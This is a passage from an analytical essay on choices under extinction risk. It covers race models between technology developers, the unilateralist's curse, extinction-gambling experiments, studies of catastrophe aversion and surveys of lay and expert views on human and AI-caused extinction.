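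A more serious problem is that people who press blue in a poll risk nothing. Soave also complains that the wording is suggestive because it introduces blue with "everyone survives". Pirate Wires rewords the question so that nothing happens to anyone who presses red, which makes blue look needlessly dangerous.

If the polls were a good guide to a real vote, they would be a reason to press blue. Someone who expected a blue share between 48% and 68% would save 2.5 people on average by pressing blue, at a 10% risk of death. But if real danger lowered that range by 20 points, to 28–48%, pressing blue would be fatal and save nobody.

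### A race in which hurrying endangers everyone

People who press red add to other people's risk only if their vote is decisive. But in a race between two rivals, either side can endanger everyone by rushing. Suppose two developers want to be first with a powerful technology. If both wait until it is safer, there is a 5% risk that everyone dies. If either rushes, the risk is 20%. A developer's life is worth 1, winning adds a prize worth *b*, and death is worth 0. A developer who rushes alone is certain to win, and each has an even chance if both rush or both wait.

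| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.95 × (1 + *b*/2) | 0.8 |
| Rush | 0.8 × (1 + *b*) | 0.8 × (1 + *b*/2) |

If the rival waits, rushing is the better choice only when 0.325*b* is more than 0.15, so *b* must exceed about 0.46. If the rival also rushes, rushing is better for any *b* above zero, because everyone already faces the 20% risk and waiting only gives up the prize.

If *b* is 1, rushing is better for each developer whatever the rival does, so both rush and each gets 1.2. Each would have got 1.425 if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly but both would be better off if neither did.

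If *b* is only 0.3, neither developer wants to rush first, but both can still end up rushing because each fears the other will. Waiting is worth about 1.09 if the rival also waits and 0.8 if the rival rushes, while rushing is worth 1.04 if the rival waits and 0.92 if the rival also rushes. A developer should therefore wait only if they think the rival is at least 70% likely to wait.

Concern for other people helps less than one might hope. Suppose a developer counts the survival of everyone else as worth *A* times their own. Against a rival who waits, rushing now pays only if

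*b* > 0.46 × (1 + *A*).

If *A* is 9, for example, the prize has to be worth more than 4.6 lives. But against a rival who rushes, any prize is still enough, since waiting doesn't make anyone safer. Two developers who would refuse, for the sake of humanity, to start the race may therefore both join it once they believe it has begun.

This assumes that a second rush adds no risk. If the risk rose from 20% to 25% when both rushed, joining the race would be worthwhile only if *b* exceeded 0.13 × (1 + *A*), and concern for others would again be a reason not to rush.

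Sharing the prize can also help. If *b* is 1 and the winner has to give the loser at least 22% of the prize, nobody gains by rushing against a rival who waits. But they would have to split the prize equally to remove the incentive to match a rival who rushes.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, analyse a similar race between more than two teams to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses any level of safety *s* from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. The prize *b* corresponds to an enmity of *b*/(1 + *b*), so the prize of 0.46 above corresponds to an enmity of about 0.32.

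Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is an extra risk ε of disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n* when there are *n* similar teams. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if this is more than 1. No team can then do better by changing its own safety level alone, a situation that game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

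The next table gives the risk of disaster in the model when μ is 2, which means that differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

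More teams and more enmity generally make the race more dangerous here. Surprisingly, so does more knowledge of the teams' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close takes risks to stay ahead. But when capability matters enough and each team knows only its own, adding teams makes the race safer, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win.

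Lower enmity always reduces the risk in this model, whereas in the two-player race a smaller prize makes no difference against a rival who is sure to rush. This is because each team's carelessness here adds danger if that team wins, so a team that minds less about losing has something to gain from more care. The model treats a losing team's carelessness as harmless, which would be too optimistic if an unfinished system could also cause a disaster.

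In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants race each other. In each round, participants chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. Unsafe choices raised the risk of a setback for a player who won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Behaviour did not differ significantly between the 60% and 90% maximums, and a separate test of participants' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. But participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their rival had done so.

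Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was weaker and was significant in only one of the two fullest statistical models. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses. The setbacks affected only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment is evidence about rivalry but not about willingness to endanger everyone.

### When the most optimistic person decides

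Even unselfish people can take bad gambles too often. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg consider several well-meaning agents, any one of whom can act without the others' agreement. Each honestly estimates whether the act would do more good than harm. If one of them is too optimistic, the act goes ahead even if all the others think it is a mistake.

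The problem resembles the winner's curse in auctions. As Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, the highest bidder may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

Suppose that a gamble is worth taking only if its risk of killing everyone is below 10%, and the true risk is 15%. Each agent's estimate has a random error that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five percentage points. An agent launches the gamble by mistake if their estimate is more than one standard deviation too low, which has a probability of about 16%. With *N* agents who make independent errors, the chance that at least one of them launches it is

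1 − 0.84^*N*.

If each agent independently has a 16% chance of taking a gamble that carries a 15% risk of killing everyone, the chance that at least one takes it is about 50% for four agents, 58% for five and 97% for twenty. A single agent would expose humanity to an average risk of 2.4% (16% of 15%), while five would expose it to 8.7% (58% of 15%), even though the five are no more selfish or careless than the one.

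The table compares ways for the five to decide. It also includes a gamble with a true risk of 5%, which they ought to launch.

| Who decides | Launch at a 15% risk | Launch at a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 58% | 99.99% |
| One person chosen in advance | 16% | 84% |
| A majority | 3% | 97% |
| The average of their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Requiring everyone to agree almost eliminates bad launches, but it lets the most pessimistic agent block a good one. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a form of the same curse and cite vetoes in the UN Security Council. A promise to wait has a similar weakness if any one party can break it. If ten developers agree to pause and each has an independent 5% chance of deciding that the pause is a mistake, the pause has a 60% chance of holding.

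Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents should become less willing to act alone, by enough to remove the group's bias. They describe three ways to do this.

The agents can share their evidence and reasoning. If this leads them to a common estimate as good as the average in the table, it nearly solves the problem. But they may still disagree, and sharing information can be dangerous, for instance when they disagree about whether to publish a way to make a weapon. Sharing also can't correct an error that all the agents make. If all five relied on the same faulty study, the chance of a bad launch would be 16% under every rule in the table.

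Agents who can't communicate can each allow for the curse on their own. One agent's decision to launch makes a difference only if nobody else launches, so each should ask how good the gamble is likely to be given that all the others have judged it too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious this should make them if the true values of such gambles vary around the break-even point as widely as the estimates vary around the truth. With two agents, each should launch only if the gamble seems better than break-even by 0.54 standard deviations (here, an estimated risk below 7.3%). With four, it should seem better by one standard deviation (a risk below 5%). This stricter threshold cuts the chance that at least one of four agents launches at a true risk of 15% from 50% to 9%, while a gamble with a true risk of 5% still goes ahead 94% of the time.

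*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* therefore objects to treating the curse as a flaw that comes with being an agent. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational agents can manage it, but they doubt that people can do the calculation in practice, because it requires knowing how many others could act, how large everyone's errors are, and whether the others are making the same adjustment.

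Their last remedy is for each agent to keep their own opinion but defer to the group when acting. The agents can follow existing laws, hold a vote, or act only if they think a majority would approve. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a 1975 conference at Asilomar, which produced guidelines for continuing the research.

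It isn't obvious who should vote. A poll of those able to launch the gamble leaves out people who chose not to develop that ability because they thought the gamble was a bad idea, which biases the vote towards launching. And if a mistake would kill everyone, the other 8 billion people also have a stake in the result. Bostrom and colleagues mention both problems but don't resolve them.

The main objection is that progress has often depended on people who defied the majority. Bostrom and colleagues consider Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have disapproved. They admit that conformity might not have improved history overall. But they reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the curse brought them closer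 to the right amount of it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their admission about history to argue against them.

The historical record is even less reassuring for gambles with everyone's life. People can learn from a bad leak, or from the release of rabbits in Australia, because they survive to study it. If one optimist's mistake killed everyone, no historian would be left to record it, so we can infer little about how likely such a mistake is from the fact that none has been recorded.

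## What do people choose when they are offered such gambles?

Experimenters can't offer anyone a real chance of killing everybody. They can ask about imaginary deaths or replace death with a loss of actual money, which makes the choice real but far less serious.

### A game that can end early

Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024) used gambles for money in *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*. Players choose 100 times between two lotteries. The safe one pays 1p or nothing, with equal chances. The risky one pays 10p with probability 47.5%, pays nothing with probability 47.5%, and causes "extinction" with probability 5%. An extinct player earns nothing more but still has to click through the remaining rounds, with a mushroom cloud on the screen in place of the piggy bank.

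In the Keep version, extinct players keep what they have already won. In the Lose version, they lose that too.

In Keep, the risky lottery pays 4.75p on average and the safe one 0.5p, so taking the risk gains 4.25p but reduces the player's expected later earnings by 5%. The gain and loss are equal when expected later earnings are 85p. These earnings fall as the rounds run out, so the best strategy is to play safe through round 56 and then take the risk in each of the remaining 44 rounds. The chance of surviving all 44 is 10% (0.95^44).

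The switch comes 44 rounds from the end, however long the game is. In a game of 1,000 rounds, players should play safe for the first 956.

In Lose, each risk also endangers the money in the piggy bank, so players should take risks while there is little in it. Maier and colleagues calculate the best strategy backwards from the last round. This strategy depends on the player's luck, but it is close to choosing the risky lottery until it has paid out four times and then playing safe. If we ignore the rounds that pay nothing, each risky draw is a win with probability 0.475/0.525. The chance of four wins before extinction is therefore (0.475/0.525)^4, or 67%.

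After removing people who failed checks of attention or understanding, Maier and colleagues had 157 participants, 90 in Keep and 67 in Lose.

| | Keep | Lose |
|---|---|---|
| Best strategy | safe at first, then risky | risky at first, then safe |
| Estimated share of risky choices at round 50 | 47% | 10% |
| Risky choices over time | more frequent | less frequent |
| Survivors if everyone played best | 10% | 67% |
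| Actual survivors | 23% | 57% |

The players clearly noticed the difference between the two versions. In Lose, they came so close to the best strategy that the shortfall in survivors could be due to chance. This surprised Maier and colleagues, who had not guessed that the best strategy would start with taking risks. But a player can do roughly the right thing without any mathematics, by gambling until the piggy bank looks worth protecting.

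In Keep, significantly more people survived than would have under the best strategy, and Maier and colleagues conclude that these players were averse to risk. But the number of survivors doesn't show when people took their risks, and in Keep the timing matters more. A player who takes 29 risks has a 23% chance of surviving, whatever the order, but earns about £1.09 on average by taking them at the end, only 4p less than with the best strategy, and about 82p by taking them at the start.

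In a conference abstract from the year before, *Risky choices with potentially ‘fatal’ outcomes*, Maier, Kellen and colleagues had called people "far too risk-seeking" in the early rounds. The two conclusions are compatible if Keep players take too many risks early and too few late. The longer *Decision making under extinction risk*, which covers three experiments and includes near-extinctions, reports that people choose fairly good strategies but chase their losses, respond too weakly to how much is at stake, and neglect the earnings they would miss by going extinct.

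Another version of the game lets players pay to reduce their risk of extinction. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, the chance of extinction in a round is 2.5%, 5% or 10%, and an extinct player loses everything. Each 2p a player spends halves the risk for that round. Suppose a player's current and expected future winnings total £1. Against a 10% risk, the first 2p saves 5p on average and the second saves 2.5p, but a third would save only 1.25p, so the player should spend 4p. Against a 2.5% risk, even the first 2p saves only 1.25p, so the player should spend nothing. The participants spent too much on small risks and too little on large ones, and more of them went extinct than would have under the best strategy.

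"Best" in all these games means earning the most money on average, so a player who gives up a few pence to be surer of the rest has not necessarily made a mistake. It is also unclear whether Keep or Lose is more like death. Extinction resembles Keep in that it would not undo the good lives people have already lived. But for someone like Scheffler's cancer researcher, whose work is worth little until she finishes it, dying early is more like Lose.

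### Sharing a risk of losing money

Rheinberger and Treich describe a 2008 experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which six players risked only their own money. Each started with €40 and could pay into a common fund over ten rounds, without communicating. If the fund reached €120, all six kept what they had left. If it didn't, there was a 90% chance that they would all lose everything.

Each person ends with €20 if everyone pays €2 a round, but can expect only €4 if nobody pays anything. Yet only half of the ten groups settled on the better outcome. Groups in later experiments did much better when they could communicate, so uncertainty about what the others would do was probably a bigger problem than a taste for shared danger. *Collective Decision-Making Under Extinction Risk* proposes comparing people who face extinction risks alone with people who face them in a group, to separate failures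 of cooperation from misunderstandings of risk.

In other experiments, people choose between money versions of the shared coin and the opposed coins. With the shared coin, two people either both receive $5 or both receive $50. With the opposed coins, one receives $5 and the other $50. Each person's own prospects are the same either way. López-Vargas found in 2014 that people take substantially more risk when both get the same amount, but two other experiments that Rheinberger and Treich cite don't support this. People's preferences may also differ between gains and losses. Rohde and Rohde found that people prefer independent chances of winning to shared ones, whereas Friedl and colleagues found that people pay more to insure against independent losses than against shared ones, which suggests that they mind shared losses less.

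The same may not be true of deaths, because disliking losing money while someone else keeps theirs is a very different motive from grief. If it were true, people would prefer a shared danger to separate ones.

### Choices over death tolls

By Keeney's theorem, making independent risks more equal makes the number of deaths more variable. In *Equity and Public Risk*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) tested whether people mind unequal risks or a variable number of deaths more. They asked whether society should sacrifice one unidentified person so that 99 others live, or let all 100 face independent risks of one in a hundred. Both options mean one expected death, but only the second could kill more than one person. Of 118 people, 100 chose the sacrifice.

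When Keller and Sarin repeated the test in 1988, 42 of 53 people chose the independent risks. Support for the sacrifice fell from 85% to 21%, which is too large a drop to be due to chance, even though both samples were small.

Keller and Sarin also described a disease that threatens 100 islanders, half of them northerners and half southerners. A health officer has too little serum to protect everybody fully. Sharing it equally gives each islander a 10% risk of death. Giving it all to the northerners lowers their risk to 5% and leaves the southerners at 15%. Ten people die on average either way, and 52 of the 53 participants chose to share the serum equally.

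Rheinberger and Treich count this as evidence against catastrophe aversion, because equal risks make the death toll more variable. But the standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with equal shares and 2.96 with unequal ones, a difference too small to notice without calculating it. Participants also said which option was fairer, and their answers matched their choices almost perfectly. It seems they wanted to be fair to the southerners and gave little thought to the spread of deaths.

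Rheinberger's own experiment of 2010 is better designed to isolate attitudes to large accidents. Participants chose between road-safety options that differed in how often accidents happened and how many people they killed. Their choices fitted a curve on which an accident that kills *d* people is as bad as *d*^0.84 accidents that kill one person each. On this curve, an accident that kills six people is about 4.5 times as bad as one that kills one person, so it is less bad than six accidents that kill one person each.

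Blame may explain some of this. Participants said afterwards that the planner should answer for a series of small accidents, but they attributed rare large ones to chance. The options also involved only one to six deaths a year, so the participants' choices don't support extending the curve to much larger accidents. Doing so would imply that an accident with 10,000 deaths is only about 2,300 times as bad as one with a single death.

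Rheinberger and Treich's review lists 19 results from studies of this kind. In 13 of them people preferred the more variable death toll, in three they preferred the steadier one, and three were mixed. The tally is enough to refute the idea that people are generally averse to catastrophes, at least when they have to answer as a social planner. It is weaker evidence that they like variable death tolls, because it includes results like the one from the serum problem.

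Jones-Lee and Loomes surveyed 222 people about the London Underground. 20% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number spread over several accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Because the question fixes the number of deaths, it tests whether people mind deaths happening together, not whether they mind uncertainty about how many will die.

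The studies that did find catastrophe aversion suggest some reasons for the disagreement. The participants in one were 22 senior French officials responsible for public safety, who may have had their jobs in mind. Another, by Itaoka and colleagues, was about nuclear accidents that could kill thousands, and its participants paid attention to the number of deaths but neglected the probability. People dread nuclear accidents and can do little to avoid them, whereas drivers feel they have some control over accidents on the road.

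People may also respond less strongly to each additional death as the toll rises. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found that people were largely insensitive to the number of lives an intervention saved when many more were at risk. A disaster with 1,000 deaths may therefore feel less than ten times as bad as one with 100. That would lead people to accept gambles with variable death tolls, but it would do little to justify that choice, since the thousandth victim loses as much as the first.

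### Six hundred people, or six

The best-known choice over death tolls is the "Asian disease" problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme saves 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the options were described by how many people would be saved, 72% of respondents chose the certain programme. When the same options were described by how many would die, 78% chose the gamble.

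When Druckman later gave both the number of lives saved and the number of deaths, 43% chose the certain programme, compared with 68% when he mentioned only lives saved and 23% when he mentioned only deaths.

In this problem's gamble, all 600 people live or die together. The psychologist X. T. Wang varied the number of people at risk and their relation to the chooser. People tended to prefer the gamble when the group was small or related to them.

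If the problem involved six members of a family, the certain programme would save two of them, and the gamble would have a one-third chance of saving all six. On average two people survive either way, but under the certain programme the two survivors lose four relatives. Schelling gave this loss as his reason for letting a family fly together. A chooser may also feel that the certain programme means abandoning four people they could name, and would be less likely to feel this way about 400 strangers.

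Neither reason would apply if the six were the whole of humanity. The gamble would then have a two-thirds chance of ending the species, while the certain programme might leave two people who could have children. Someone could therefore reasonably choose the gamble for an ordinary family but not for the last one.

### Is the last step the worst?

Parfit expected most people to think that the step from peace to a war that kills 99% of people is greater than the step from that war to extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a catastrophe that kills 80% rather than 99%, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, 80% dead and 100% dead. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the first or second step was greater. The table gives the share who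 chose the second step, from 80% to 100%.

| Version | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors go on to a far better world | 77% | 67% |

The samples included 1,251 British and 855 American participants, and each figure is based on 144 to 221 answers. All the differences from the plain question are statistically significant except the one for sterility in the US sample.

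Parfit was therefore right that most people would think the first step greater, even on terms that should have helped his own view. The first step involves 99 times as many deaths as the second in his version, but only four times as many when it kills 80% of people.

Schubert and colleagues attribute the answers to the plain question partly to sympathy for the victims, which draws attention to the number of deaths. The zebra and sterility versions weaken that sympathy, and more people then choose the second step. The zebra result could also be due to many people valuing zebras mainly as a species and caring little about any particular zebra.

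The version in the last row changes the facts by guaranteeing that the survivors recover and that their descendants live without war, crime or depression. Someone who changes their answer on learning this is not being inconsistent, because the loss from extinction depends on what the survivors' future would have been.

The effect of the reminder is harder to interpret. The reminder mentions only that humanity could have a long future if some people survive and will have none if everyone dies, which participants presumably knew. They may not have been thinking about the future until they read it, or they may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted. The Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019) concludes that lay views about how bad extinction is may be "relatively unstable".

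People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to choose the second step. So were people who already considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 24 of 28 of whom chose it when asked the plain question. These results don't show that the choice is right, because the second group had probably met Parfit's argument before, and reflective people may be quicker to think of future generations, whether or not they ought to give them much weight.

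### How likely must extinction be?

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should become society's highest priority. The median answer among 185 Americans was 30%, and their median estimate of the actual likelihood was 5%. Among 143 Chinese participants, the medians were 40% and 15%.

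Someone who answers 30% may only mean that hospitals and schools should come first until the risk reaches 30%. They might not accept a 29% risk in return for cheap energy, so these figures don't measure how much risk people would accept.

The answers also seem to have little connection with people's priorities. In another experiment, some participants first considered a risk to everyone in a city of a million people. This lowered their median answer for humanity from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave extinction no higher priority against healthcare, education and other problems than other participants did. Humanity is about 8,000 times as large as such a city, so a person who multiplied deaths by probability would be equally concerned about a risk to humanity that was 8,000 times less likely. Wording matters too. About 63% of the first American sample agreed that reducing extinction risks should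 be the very highest priority, but when another sample ranked eight social problems, extinction came sixth on average, behind law and order.

Surveys about AI usually ask for a different number again, the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the question for the audience of an event at Harvard University. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. The audience chose to attend, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later, so we can't attribute the gap to any one cause.

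To learn what risk of extinction people would accept, we have to offer them something in return. We cannot infer it from how likely they think extinction is, because one person may say 50% and another 5%, and both may think that 1% is already too much.

*should we build asi* presents such a gamble as an imaginary global vote on building an artificial superintelligence. If a majority votes yes, there is a 90% chance of a world without disease, in which people live as long as they like and everyone is richer than the richest person today. There is a 10% chance of "Extinction — every human being on Earth is killed."

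The models in earlier sections imply different votes on this ballot. With a gamma of 2, Jones's planner would vote no if offered infinite consumption alone, for which it accepts a risk of up to 7%, but yes if mortality also halved, which raises the limit to 30%. In the example based on Bostrom's longer lives, someone who counted a trillion future people would accept a risk of up to 13% and vote yes, while someone who counted a hundred trillion would vote no.

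A single vote shows only whether a person's threshold is above or below 10%. We could narrow it down by asking the same person about 1%, 5% and 20%. But people may vote no for other reasons, such as not believing in the promised utopia, objecting to risking other people's lives without their consent, or hoping for a safer launch later.

### From what people choose to what they ought to choose

Some choices are mistakes by the experimenter's standard. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked people to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent dangers so as to give humanity the best chance of surviving all of them. That overall chance is the product of the separate chances of survival, which makes the worst danger more important than it looks. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance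 of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% gives an overall chance of 3.6%, compared with 3.2% from raising the 40% to 80%.

The 783 Americans who completed the first experiment responded sensibly to how much good the money could do against each danger. But they spread it too evenly and gave too little to the dangers that humanity was least likely to survive. Rewording the problem in terms of survival did not cure this. Since everybody had the same goal, we can call these answers errors without settling any dispute about values. (A participant who distrusted the stated probabilities might have had a reason to spread the money, but the task gave them no grounds for distrust.)

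We can't correct the answers to Parfit's question in the same way. A person who thinks the first 80% of deaths matter more may have forgotten to consider the future, or may hold a person-affecting view and stand by it after long reflection, and we can't tell which from the experiment.

The disease problem is different because people's answers to it are inconsistent. Someone who chooses the certain programme when they read about lives saved, and the gamble when they read about deaths, has no settled preference between the two. A government that wanted to respect that person's attitude to risk, as Buchak and Pettigrew recommend, could not do so because the person has no definite attitude.

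Survey answers matter most to theories that start from what people want. Harsanyi's planner needs to know whether people care about dying together, and a survey could test Häggström's claim that the average person would refuse even a 1% risk for a thousand-year life. Such evidence matters much less to the impersonal total view, which gives the loss of future lives the same weight however little present people care about them. Rheinberger and Treich doubt that experiments can be used to choose between ethical axioms at all, since people often give answers that favour themselves and it is unclear how to ask a layperson about a technical axiom.

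Even for theories that start from preferences, imaginary choices about a poisoned pill or a blue button are weak evidence, because people lose nothing by choosing badly. The games with money give players something to lose, but the worst outcome is the loss of about a pound.
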